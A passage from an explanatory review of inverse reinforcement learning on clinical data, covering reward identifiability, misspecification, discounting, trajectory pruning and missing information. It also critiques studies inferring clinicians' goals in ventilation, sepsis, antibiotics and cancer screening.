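1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, and a program needs only a few extra instructions to do so. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
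2. The last three rows of the table need little more than the policy, so they are close to the simplest explanations possible.
3. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to a program. A sensible explanation is therefore about as simple as its opposite.
4. An explanation that people would find sensible also has to describe the person's biases, which makes it more complex than the degenerate ones.

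The argument is partly informal because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, so the conclusion holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense nobody has defined exactly.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst must add "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Soft-optimality is one such assumption, and others describe particular biases. Evans and colleagues, for example, infer preferences together with short-sighted planning or a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

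*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews some of these attempts. Chan and colleagues found in experiments that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. In 2019, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data in a separate step, but met serious practical difficulties. A hospital could try something similar by giving clinicians a stated goal and observing how they err when treating simulated patients, but it would still have to assume that they err in the same way with real patients.

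In medicine, the argument matters more when two explanations are both plausible, such as that a clinician cares less about harm or that the clinician underestimates it. The extreme explanations are easy to dismiss, because hardly anyone believes that clinicians are trying to harm patients and failing.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

An analyst can sometimes recover an adequate reward even if the expert does not exactly follow the assumed behavioural model. Skalse and Abate study when this is possible, using two standards of adequacy. The weaker standard requires the recovered reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The table gives their results for unlimited data and unrestricted rewards.

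| Assumed model | Harmless by the weaker standard | Harmless by the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exponential in each action's value, with the best behaviour afterwards | Any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong level of randomness |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | Only a wrong level of randomness |

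The middle row is the model that Ramachandran and Amir used. Its weaker guarantee covers a wide range of behaviour, including that of clinicians who choose more carefully in emergencies than in mild cases, as Bui and colleagues' objection would suggest. The stronger guarantee does not cover these clinicians, because it holds only if the assumed level of randomness is wrong by the same factor in every state.

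For example, suppose a clinician with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gives the moderate dose to 80% of patients but, through carelessness, gives 10% the high dose and waits with the other 10%. These are the frequencies of the ten-patient record, so the exponential model again assigns weights of 0.62 and 0.83. The moderate dose still has the highest reward, as the weaker standard requires. But the high dose and waiting have equal rewards under these weights, whereas the clinician's true weights give the high dose 1 point more than waiting.

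Recovered weights that identify the best option for some patients may not do so for others. For a patient who would suffer 2.5 times the usual harm from either dose, the moderate dose is worth 0.5 under the true weights and −0.4 under the recovered ones, so the recovered weights favour waiting when the true weights favour treatment.

### Small errors in the dynamics or the discount factor

The analyst also has to specify how patients respond to treatment and how heavily the clinician discounts the future. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models is robust to errors in either. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores harmless differences such as shaping. An arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, at which the two rewards are almost unrelated.

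This happens because large rewards for different results of the same action can cancel out. Suppose a clinician values a cure at 100 and a failure at −100, and chooses waiting and a drug equally often because each cures 50% of patients. If the analyst estimates that the drug cures 51%, the fitted reward must include a 2-point penalty for the drug to explain why the clinician does not prefer it. That penalty is as large as the moderate dose's whole advantage over waiting in the treatment example.

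A wrong discount factor has a similar effect on shaping terms. If the analyst's γ is off by 0.001 and a state's potential is 1,000, the terms that should cancel leave an error of 1 point.

These worst-case results allow any reward function. An analyst who fixes the objectives in advance and limits the size of their weights also limits how large the cancelling terms can be. Skalse and Abate's third result is that tiny changes in the observed policy can produce a very different reward. This is less worrying because their proof relies on experts who are almost indifferent between all their options, and they consider such experts unlikely.

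A more basic error would be to assume the wrong form of discounting. The standard models discount exponentially, by γᵗ, whereas research on human behaviour suggests that a hyperbolic weight, 1/(1 + kt), fits people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the value of the whole plan at the start is

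−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so the person buys the membership. When the time comes to exercise, the value of going ahead is −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home instead.

If someone pays for a membership and never uses it, an analyst who assumes exponential discounting might conclude that the person enjoys owning it. A clinical equivalent is a patient who starts a treatment with unpleasant side effects and then abandons it. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. With any other kind, the plan that looks best at the start may not look best later, so people can disagree about which policy is best. The 2025 paper concludes that behaviour alone generally cannot identify the optimal policy for a person who discounts non-exponentially.

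### Removing the decisions that look wrong

An analyst can also try to remove mistakes from the data. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues did this in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024), using MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They studied 4,488 patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis, and grouped the patients' measurements into 200 states for each condition. The treatments for hypotension were vasopressors, a dose of epinephrine, both or neither. The treatments for sepsis were ventilation, glucocorticoids, antibiotics, vasoactive drugs or none.

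The method has four steps:

1. Fit a maximum-entropy reward to all the trajectories, with one number between −1 and 1 for each state.
2. At each step of a trajectory, compare the average reward of the next state after the clinician's action with the average after the action that the fitted reward recommends.
3. Score the trajectory by C = exp(average of chosen minus recommended), and discard the half with the lowest scores.
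4. Fit a new reward to the remaining half.

A trajectory with shortfalls of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would score exp(−0.1), or 0.90. The score uses only the next state's reward, so a treatment that helps later can look like a mistake.

Bovenzi and colleagues report that the state rewards that changed mostly increased for hypotension. For sepsis, the changes went in both directions and varied widely. Trajectories with low scores also tended to end in states with lower rewards, but those rewards came from the same kind of model that produced the scores. In an independent check, pruning was not significantly linked to death in hospital for either condition (p = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis). Bovenzi and colleagues call death a crude outcome and suggest that the return of normal vital signs or the length of stay might be more informative.

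### Differences between groups of patients

Bovenzi and colleagues also asked whether some groups received more of the apparently mistaken treatment. Their method pruned patients at similar rates across race, insurance, language and marital status, except that it pruned Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis more often. They then estimated how much more reward each group would get from the consensus treatment. The table shows the significant differences for hypotension.

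| Group with more to gain | Compared with | Difference in reward | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | White patients | 0.0098 | 0.026 |
| Medicaid patients | Medicare patients | 0.0111 | 0.0098 |
| Single patients | Married patients | 0.0138 | reported as 0 |
| Single patients | Divorced patients | 0.0119 | 0.0021 |
| Single patients | Widowed patients | 0.0159 | reported as 0 |

The study found no significant differences between groups for sepsis, and suggests that clearer guidelines leave less room for bias. For hypotension, it interprets the racial difference as a possible sign of unequal care and suggests that married patients may benefit from having someone to speak up for them. It also suggests that age may explain some of the differences, since widowed and divorced patients are likely to be older.

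The evidence for these findings is weak. The differences are about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's summary table reports 16 tests, so a strict correction for multiple testing would require a p-value below about 0.003. Marital status meets that threshold easily, but race (p = 0.036 overall) and insurance (p = 0.007) do not. The paper also contradicts itself. Its introduction reports group differences for sepsis and a uniform gain for hypotension, while the results and discussion report the reverse. The summary table marks language as significant and insurance as not significant, while the text states the opposite.

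### Does pruning find mistakes?

The method's main problem is that it is circular. It uses the consensus reward to identify mistaken treatments, then measures the benefit of correcting them with a reward fitted to the trajectories that agreed with the consensus reward. It would therefore show an improvement even if the consensus were wrong. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial model could discard relevant data, and suggest running the method from several starting points and pruning a little at a time.

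In the ten-patient record, discarding the two patients who did not receive the moderate dose raises agreement with the consensus from 80% to 100%. But if the untreated patient had failing kidneys, this discards a correct decision. It also discards the only choices that could narrow the trade-off to a range smaller than ½ to 3.

Bovenzi and colleagues argue that pruning moves the best-rewarded states closer to clinical norms. In the sepsis data, however, patients in all 25 of the best-rewarded states after pruning are breathing pure oxygen, compared with an average of 97% oxygen before pruning. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and clinicians normally reserve pure oxygen for patients in serious trouble, so this is unlikely to be the condition they most want their patients to reach.

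The result may be an artefact of the data. The worst states also average 94% oxygen after pruning, so the recorded values may be unreliable, or filling in missing values may have distorted them. Alternatively, patients may have spent a lot of time in those states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* notes that likelihood-based fitting tends to give high rewards to whatever occurs often in the data. In either case, the reward for sepsis needs checking before anyone uses it to call a clinician's decision wrong.

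The hypotension results also depend on how much the method prunes. Discarding half the trajectories at random barely changed the best states, so the changes from scored pruning were not just due to having less data. But at the 20% setting, which appears to be the share of trajectories kept, the average heart rate in the best states rose from 77 to 103 beats per minute and blood lactate rose from 1.92 to 2.13, both away from normal.

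### When the doctor saw something the record omits

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption, that the clinicians were near-optimal, and ask how much information the records must be missing for their actions to make sense. Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez worked on both studies.

In an example from Benac and colleagues, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary inference may suggest that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. They write that an analyst who trusts the data collection might accept this conclusion, while one who trusts the doctors would suspect that something is missing. The recorded choices are consistent with both explanations.

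Their method has two stages. The analyst first fits a reward to the recorded information alone, then freezes it. In the second stage, each patient's trajectory gets its own adjustments, which raise or lower the reward of particular treatments in particular regions of the recorded states. The algorithm looks for small adjustments that make the clinician's actions likely:

adjusted reward = shared reward + patient-specific adjustments

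A penalty discourages large adjustments. It applies to each adjustment only once per trajectory, because a single unrecorded fact can affect many decisions. The average total size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

In the treatment example, suppose both shared weights are 0.5. Waiting is then worth 2 points less than the moderate dose, so a 2-point adjustment makes the decision to leave one patient untreated look reasonable. If the patient actually had failing kidneys, the real change was larger, because the moderate dose was worth 3 points less than usual and the high dose 9 points less. The method therefore estimates the smallest change that the missing information could have made, and it cannot identify what that information was.

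Benac and colleagues first tested the measure in simulated navigation, where they controlled the hidden information. The required adjustments averaged 1.2 in size with one hidden left-or-right instruction and 2.7 with two independent ones. When one instruction controlled both turns, the average was only 1.1, so the measure reflected the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions it affected.

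They then hid measurements in data from a simulator of brain-tumour treatment, with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy, and in real records of hypotension treatment from MIMIC-IV. The table shows how often the fitted policy matched the expert's action before and after the adjustments.

| Data | Information available to the analyst | Match before | Match after | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
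| Cancer simulator | All but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

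The adjustments grow, as they should, when the simulator hides more information, and they hardly change when measurements that carry little information about treatment are added. In the time-only simulation, the largest adjustments fell around months 3, 9 and 22, where the unadjusted policy made most of its errors. An analyst could use the size of the adjustments to choose which decisions to investigate.

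The improvement in matching is much weaker evidence. In the intensive-care test, each stay had 30 adjustment regions and four treatments, so the method could set 120 numbers per patient after seeing what the clinician did. A match of about 90% shows that these numbers can account for most of the otherwise unexplained variation. Benac and colleagues compare it favourably with the 50% to 60% matched by earlier methods, but those methods did not fit separate adjustments for each patient.

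The remaining size of 5.63 also has more than one possible explanation, including unrecorded bedside observations, differing preferences among clinicians, and ordinary mistakes. Its units depend on the assumed level of randomness, so it is most useful for comparing different sets of measurements from the same patients. If the size falls sharply when a hospital adds a measurement, that measurement probably matters to clinicians. A large remaining size calls for caution in estimating how well a new policy would perform, because the missing information may have affected both the treatment and the outcome.

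In hypotension, how to handle a patient whose treatment departed from the consensus depends on the starting assumption. Bovenzi and colleagues would exclude the patient, while Benac and colleagues would make an adjustment for that patient. The trajectories cannot show which choice is right, but interviews with clinicians or reviews of their written notes could.

### Learning from experts who are all imperfect

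An analyst may be willing to accept that every expert makes mistakes, without specifying how the mistakes arise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the behavioural model with a limit on how far each expert falls short of the best possible policy. For expert k, the limit εₖ gives the constraint

(value of the best policy) − (value of expert k's policy) ≤ εₖ

The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy this constraint for every expert.

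Suppose one doctor always waits and another always gives the high dose, and the analyst believes that each falls short of the best policy by at most 2 points. Let the two weights add up to 1, with w on circulation. The moderate dose is worth 8w − 2 and the high dose 14w − 6. The first doctor is within 2 points of the best only if w is at most ½, and the second only if w is at least ⅓, so w must lie between ⅓ and ½. The moderate dose is best throughout that range, although neither doctor ever gave it. A maximum-entropy model fitted to the pooled records would give the moderate dose the lowest reward because it never appears in them.

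Adding an expert narrows the set of possible rewards or leaves it unchanged. The paper proves that if the limits are correct and some mixture of the experts behaves almost optimally, the true optimal policy will be close to optimal for every remaining reward. It also proves that a sufficiently varied group of experts can be enough for this guarantee even if none of them is close to optimal, as the two doctors illustrate.

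The researchers tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated expert knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the true best policy fell short of optimal under the recovered reward. As the number of experts rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. A second test involved a language model that had to use five arithmetic tools, and each expert knew one of them. The new method's reward ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

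Both tests suit the method, because each expert was reliable in one area and together the experts covered the whole task. Even then, many rewards satisfy the constraints, including one that gives everything the same value. The method therefore selects a reward that best separates the experts from a policy known to be much worse. For clinical records, someone would have to choose that worse policy.

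The limits are harder to supply. In the two-doctor example, no weights fit if the limit is 1 point for each doctor. A limit of 4 points allows weights from about 0.14 to 0.71, and any of the three options could be best within that range. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on other data. A hospital could compare its clinicians' outcomes, but to express a difference as lost reward, it would already need to know how much each outcome counts.

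## Goals inferred from clinical records

Researchers have tried to infer clinicians' goals from records of ventilation, sepsis, low blood pressure, infection, blood clotting and cancer screening. Many of these records come from MIMIC-III, a public database covering intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Nobody knows how much weight the clinicians in such data actually gave each goal, so researchers check a recovered reward indirectly, by comparing the resulting policy with the recorded treatment or by asking whether the reward agrees with guidelines or makes sense to a clinician.

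### When to take a patient off the ventilator

Keeping a patient on a ventilator too long raises costs, while taking them off too early can cause complications. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing in intensive care units*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) inferred how clinicians make this trade-off. From 8,860 admissions in MIMIC-III, they excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator or did not leave hospital alive. They then used the 707 admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol, 566 for fitting and 141 for testing.

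The state consists of 13 measurements, including heart rate, oxygen levels, age and whether the patient is on the ventilator. Every ten minutes, the policy chooses whether the patient should be on the ventilator and one of four sedation levels, giving eight possible actions. The reward has seven components, which earlier researchers wrote with guidance from clinicians in Pennsylvania. The table shows the weights that Yu and colleagues inferred, which would each be 0.14 if all seven were equal.

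| Component | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs within a normal range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sharp changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it when oxygen readings or settings break the guidelines | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Penalty for putting the patient back on it | 0.02 |

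Yu and colleagues first tried Abbeel and Ng's method of matching average scores, but it never converged. They attribute this to components whose totals depend on how long a patient stays and how often the patient goes on and off the ventilator. Factors such as bed shortages also affect both. They then switched to Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method.

They conclude that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and limiting time on the ventilator. But the weights are hard to compare because the components have different scales. Keeping a patient's heart rate in the normal range, rather than far outside it, is worth 0.26 at every step, or about 1.6 an hour, while taking the patient off the ventilator earns 0.18 once.

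The largest weight, 0.28, may even mean the opposite of what Yu and colleagues say. They describe its component as a penalty for staying on the ventilator, but the component has a plus sign in their printed formula, and the weights cannot be negative. As printed, the formula rewards keeping the patient on the ventilator. The test results in the table fit the printed formula. The last three columns give the percentage of test steps at which each policy agreed with the clinicians.

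| Policy's weights | Weight on staying off | Weight on staying on | Ventilation | Sedation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 0.12 | 0.28 | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random, first set | 0.19 | 0.07 | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
| Random, second set | 0.18 | 0.10 | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Random, third set | 0.21 | 0.04 | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

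Agreement on ventilation is almost perfect when staying on has at least as much weight as staying off, and poor otherwise. One would expect this if the program rewarded time on the ventilator and patients were on it for most of the recorded steps. Five policies are too few to establish whether that is the explanation, but the sign of the ventilation reward needs checking before anyone concludes what doctors want.

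The table also confirms Riachi and colleagues' conclusion from this study that very different weights can produce about the same agreement with clinicians. On sedation, one of the random sets did as well as the inferred weights. High agreement on ventilation is easy to achieve because a patient's status seldom changes within ten minutes. The test records average about 1,065 steps, so if a patient went on or off the ventilator three times, a rule that always repeated the current setting would be right 99.7% of the time.

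Yu and colleagues also found that the policy agreed with clinicians on sedation 44.5% of the time for patients who needed a breathing tube only once and passed the test for removing it, and 63.4% of the time for patients who needed the tube more than once. They treat the first group as examples of expert care and the second as the result of wrong decisions, so the policy more closely resembles the care they consider worse. They suggest this is because experts' rewards are harder to infer, but the policy with equal weights, which involved no inference, shows the same pattern.

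According to the paper's abstract, clinicians pay more attention to heart rate and breathing than to oxygen criteria. This claim is based on the fitted policy, which relied most on age, heart rate and respiratory rate. However, the policy with equal weights relied most on the same three measurements, so the finding does not depend on the inferred weights.

### What clinicians want from a vasopressor

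The ventilation study started with a list of objectives, whereas *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) uses a neural network to learn the objectives as well. It uses data from 17,898 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III. The state has 46 measurements, and every four hours the policy chooses no vasopressor or one of four dose ranges.

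Their method estimates the feature expectations of a new policy without trying it on patients. For a policy π, let μ(s, a) be the discounted total of each objective expected after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It satisfies

μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[μ(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π takes there. This is the usual recursion for the value of an action, with a vector in place of a single number, so a network can learn it from recorded transitions. In the treatment example with γ = 0.9, giving the moderate dose today and again tomorrow yields (6, −2) + 0.9 × (6, −2) = (11.4, −3.8). With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the value is 3.8.

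The estimates are reliable only for policies close to the clinicians', because the records contain few examples of anything else. Lee and colleagues therefore start from an imitation policy, produced by a network trained to predict both the clinician's action and the patient's next state. The network's internal variables also serve as the objectives. They then adjust the objectives' weights by Abbeel and Ng's widest-margin rule, usually for fewer than five rounds.

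The final policy chose the clinicians' dose range 79% of the time, compared with 80% for the imitation policy it started from. The agreement could therefore come mostly from the imitation policy. But two earlier methods with the same starting policy and objectives chose the clinicians' range 39% and 36% of the time, so the new method at least found a reward that preserved the agreement.

The learned objectives have no clinical names, so Lee and colleagues plotted the reward against three measurements instead of reporting weights. High doses received a higher reward when blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or the platelet count was low. Giving no dose received a higher reward when blood pressure or the platelet count was stable. Clinical experts found these patterns sensible.

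A reward for giving a vasopressor to a patient with low blood pressure mostly describes what clinicians do, without identifying the result they want. Clinicians don't give vasopressors to raise the platelet count, for example, so the pattern for platelets more likely arises because patients with few platelets tend to be sicker and need more support.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, avoid this problem by defining the reward by the patient's condition instead of the treatment. Their data covered 16,502 patients in MIMIC-III, and the state combined fixed characteristics such as age with 18 measurements updated every half hour. Each action paired one of five vasopressor levels with one of five intravenous fluid levels, giving 25 possible actions.

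The method adapts AIRL to stored data. To simulate the effect of an action, the program finds similar patients who received it and uses one of their recorded next states. This keeps the simulation from producing conditions far from the data. Training again starts from an imitation policy.

The reward uses five measurements that the researchers chose with clinicians: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and lactate. Interviews had suggested that intensive-care doctors think of these measurements in ranges, so the program learns cut-offs that divide each one into low, medium and high. This gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, each with its own reward. A penalty on having many nonzero rewards left only about 73 combinations with a reward noticeably different from zero.

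A practising intensive-care doctor then judged the result.

| Part of the reward | The doctor's view |
|---|---|
| Higher blood pressure and urine output earn more | This is the goal of both treatments |
| Blood pressure counts as low below about 47 | Lower than expected, but plausible as a level to avoid |
| Cut-off for low urine output | Matches the point at which he would act |
| High heart rate and lactate earn less | Consistent with better health, although the treatments do not target them |
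| Creatinine sometimes counts more than blood pressure | Contrary to his intuition |

The doctor explained the low blood-pressure cut-off by saying that a clinician might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. A cloned policy would reproduce the rule of acting at 55, whereas the reward may show the goal, which is to keep the pressure from falling to 47.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that the odd results for creatinine may arise because the reward only approximately reproduces the clinicians' behaviour. A more basic reason is that vasopressors and fluids can do little about creatinine, as the doctor noted, so treatment choices are weak evidence of how much clinicians care about it. The same is true of a patient's age, which treatment cannot change. When the researchers repeated the fitting, the highest and lowest rewards were consistently similar, but the order of the intermediate ones changed,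 so only the extremes deserve much confidence.

The readable reward also made the policy less accurate. Its policy matched 64.4% of the clinicians' actions, compared with 71.1% for the policy from an unrestricted AIRL reward and 73.7% for the imitation policy. Most errors fell in a neighbouring dose range, but agreement was worse at high doses. The researchers also tried to summarise the unrestricted reward with a decision tree of 243 branches, but the tree fitted badly. The reward that the doctor approved is therefore a separate explanation of the data rather than a simpler version of the unrestricted reward.

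Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward also leaves out part of the trade-off between benefit and harm. They say that clinicians keep vasopressor doses low to avoid harm from the drug, but the reward can include that harm only if it shows up in one of the five measurements. The reward therefore shows what clinicians hope to achieve but not how much harm they would accept in the process.

### Weighing predicted outcomes

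Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2021), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, define the objectives as the predicted results of each available treatment. If h is the patient's history and Y[a] is the vector of outcomes that would follow treatment a, the reward is

R(h, a) = w·E[Y[a] | h]

For example, Y might contain tumour volume and a measure of side effects. Both are undesirable, so both weights should be negative. If the weight on tumour volume has the larger magnitude, the doctor is treating aggressively.

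This form suits trade-offs because the weights apply to the predicted consequences of every option, including those the doctor rejected. The treatment example assumed such predictions, which is why failing kidneys could change the best option without changing the weights.

A hospital record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. A model has to predict the outcomes of the other treatments, which is difficult because doctors do not assign treatments at random. For example, if doctors mostly treat patients whose tumours are growing, and these patients are also prone to severe side effects, the treatment can look more harmful than it is. Bica and colleagues use a network designed to correct for such differences. The correction works only if the record includes everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome, and if every treatment had some chance of being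 given.

Errors in these predictions bias the inferred weights. If the model overestimates a drug's harm, a clinician who prescribes the drug will seem to care less about harm than they do. The clinician's own underestimate of harm had the same effect in the treatment example.

Bica and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 simulated cancer patients. The simulated doctor weighted tumour volume at −0.3 and side effects at −0.7, and both measures depended on the previous five steps. Over ten runs, the method came closest to the true weights. A version that used the patient's history but did not correct for how doctors assigned treatments usually found the right trade-off, but its results varied much more. A version that used only the current measurements failed. This is good evidence that history matters when patients respond slowly, but nothing hidden influenced treatment in the simulation,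 and its rewards had the same form as the model's.

Bica and colleagues tested their method on real data from 6,631 patients in MIMIC-III who had received antibiotics. In the inferred reward function, lowering the patient's temperature had the largest weight, followed by lowering the white blood cell count. Both are signs that an infection is resolving, and they note that the result agrees with medical guidelines. The fitted policy matched 83.4% of the recorded actions, compared with 75.3% for Lee and colleagues' method, which Bica and colleagues had extended to use patient histories.

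The match with guidelines does not show whether lowering temperature is a goal or fever is a trigger for treatment. Fever prompts doctors to suspect an infection, and they may then give antibiotics to prevent organ failure or death. If the model predicts that antibiotics lower temperature most in feverish patients, a large weight on temperature will explain the prescriptions even if the doctors care little about temperature itself. Bica and colleagues present the weights as a description of how doctors effectively behave, and do not claim that doctors calculate predicted outcomes or add them up.

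### Missed cancers and unnecessary procedures

Cancer screening involves a trade-off between finding cancer early and subjecting healthy people to unnecessary procedures. In *Generating Reward Functions using IRL Towards Individualized Cancer Screening*, Petousis, Han and colleagues applied maximum-entropy inference to this problem. Their lung data came from 5,694 participants in the National Lung Screening Trial who had a single reported nodule. Their breast data came from a University of California registry and covered 4,131 cases, each consisting of four consecutive screenings of one breast.

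Each model has three states: no cancer, an uncertain or benign finding, and confirmed cancer. The clinician can continue screening or intervene, for instance with a biopsy. The true state is unknown when the program recommends an action, so the program assigns a probability to each state and updates these probabilities after every scan. During fitting, however, Petousis and colleagues treat the states as known, because the records include the eventual diagnoses.

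Their version of maximum entropy gives rewards to states, not to actions taken in states, so they fit one set of rewards to the sequence of states and another to the sequence of actions, scale both to lie between −1 and 1, and multiply them. They explain that states with fewer visits receive lower rewards, so confirmed cancer receives the lowest. That ranking is sensible here, but the method would give the same low reward to any rare outcome, including a desirable one.

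The scaling may also determine part of the trade-off. If it always sets the highest value to 1 and the lowest to −1, two actions must receive those values. Suppose continued screening and no cancer get 1, while intervention and confirmed cancer get −1. Intervening on a healthy person then scores 1 × (−1) = −1, and continuing to screen a person with cancer scores (−1) × 1 = −1. The two errors get the same score even if no clinician considers them equally bad.

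Petousis and colleagues checked the policies against both the clinicians' decisions and patients' later diagnoses. In breast screening, the policy and the physicians both detected 97% to 100% of cancers. The policy's false-positive rate was below 3%, slightly higher than the physicians' rate. In lung screening, 2% to 5% of the people the policy selected for intervention had cancer, compared with 2% to 6% of those the physicians selected. The lung policy missed more cancers than the physicians did at the first and third screenings and fewer at the second.

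These results support the policies more than the rewards. In breast screening, clinicians in practice perform a biopsy only after a scan with a suspicion score of 4 or more, so a model given the score can reproduce most decisions with very different rewards. The researchers also found that more aggressive reward functions detected more cancers but also produced more false positives. The balance between detection and false positives therefore depends on the reward they selected, and they acknowledge that more than one can fit the data.

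### Comparing the care of different groups

Inferred goals could also help to identify unequal care, which Bovenzi and colleagues investigated by pruning apparent mistakes. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) instead train a policy on the treatment of one group of sepsis patients, apply it to the records of another group, and measure how far its choices differ from the treatment the second group received. The groups can differ in sex, ethnicity, insurance or the guidelines in force at the time.

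Jeong and colleagues use behavioural cloning, GAIL and inverse reinforcement learning, with rewards related to death and to dangerously high or low blood pressure. Their data include 9,306 stays from MIMIC-IV, which covers the same hospital as MIMIC-III, and 54,594 patients from Mass General Brigham, a network of 12 hospitals in New England. Each action again combines one of five vasopressor levels with one of five fluid levels.

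In the treatment example, suppose clinicians wait with 9% of the patients in group A, give 67% the moderate dose and give 24% the high dose. In group B, they wait with 24%, give 67% the moderate dose and give 9% the high dose. If both groups have the same recorded condition, that condition can't explain the difference in treatment. Fitting each group separately gives weights of 0.5 on both benefit and harm for group A, and 0.4 on benefit and 0.7 on harm for group B, so clinicians seem to weigh harm 1.75 times as heavily as benefit for group B.

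But the clinicians would make the same choices if they used the same weights for all patients, and patients in group B got 0.8 times the usual benefit from the drug and 1.4 times the usual harm. That would suggest care adapted to need, whereas different weights for group B would suggest unequal care. Comparing policies can identify differences to investigate, but deciding between the explanations requires evidence about how each group responds to the drug.

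### Which objectives recur?

The table compares the studies that describe what their reward favours. The agreement figures cannot be used to rank the studies because the number of actions and the length of each step differ between them.

| Study | Treatment | Where the objectives came from | What the reward favours | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Ventilation and sedation | Seven hand-written components | Stable vital signs; time on the ventilator counts, but its sign is unclear | 53.9% |
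| Lee and colleagues | Vasopressors in sepsis | Learned by a network | High doses for low blood pressure, high heart rate or few platelets | 79% |
| Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez | Vasopressors and fluids | Five measurements chosen with clinicians | Higher blood pressure and urine output | 64.4% |
| Bica and colleagues | Antibiotics | Predicted outcomes | Lower temperature, then lower white cell count | 83.4% |
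| Petousis and colleagues | Cancer screening | Cancer status and previous action | States and actions that occur often | – |

Heart rate matters in the first three studies, and blood pressure matters in both vasopressor studies. The blood pressure result is encouraging but not surprising, because vasopressors are given to raise blood pressure. The two vasopressor studies share two authors and a database, so their agreement is weak evidence that the finding would hold elsewhere.

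The studies' findings differ in large part because their rewards included different objectives. The ventilation study could not find a weight on blood pressure because its reward had no such component. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez included temperature and white cell count in the patient's state but not in the reward, so they could not have obtained the result of the antibiotic study. Neither the ventilation study nor the study of low blood pressure included survival as an objective, although clinicians presumably care about blood pressure and breathing largely because they affect survival.

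Leaving out an objective also distorts the weights of those that remain. Suppose the clinician in the treatment example weights the two objectives at 0.5 each, but an analyst includes only the circulation score in the model. Maximum-entropy fitting then gives circulation a weight of 0.13, and the model predicts that 47% of patients will get the high dose, when the clinician gives it to 24%. The clinician is avoiding a harm that the model omits, but the analyst might conclude that the clinician cares little about circulation and chooses carelessly.

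Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, try to avoid choosing a list. They use MIMIC-III to study heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Earlier work on heparin usually built the reward from a clotting test called aPTT, but they point out that clinicians also consider emergencies, other illnesses and other drugs. Their reward is a neural network that can use any recorded measurement. The program raises the reward of the clinicians' trajectories and lowers the reward of trajectories that its current policy produces in a learned model of patients. To limit errors in that model, it trains seven networks, keeps the best five, and reduces the estimated value of actions that lead far from the data.

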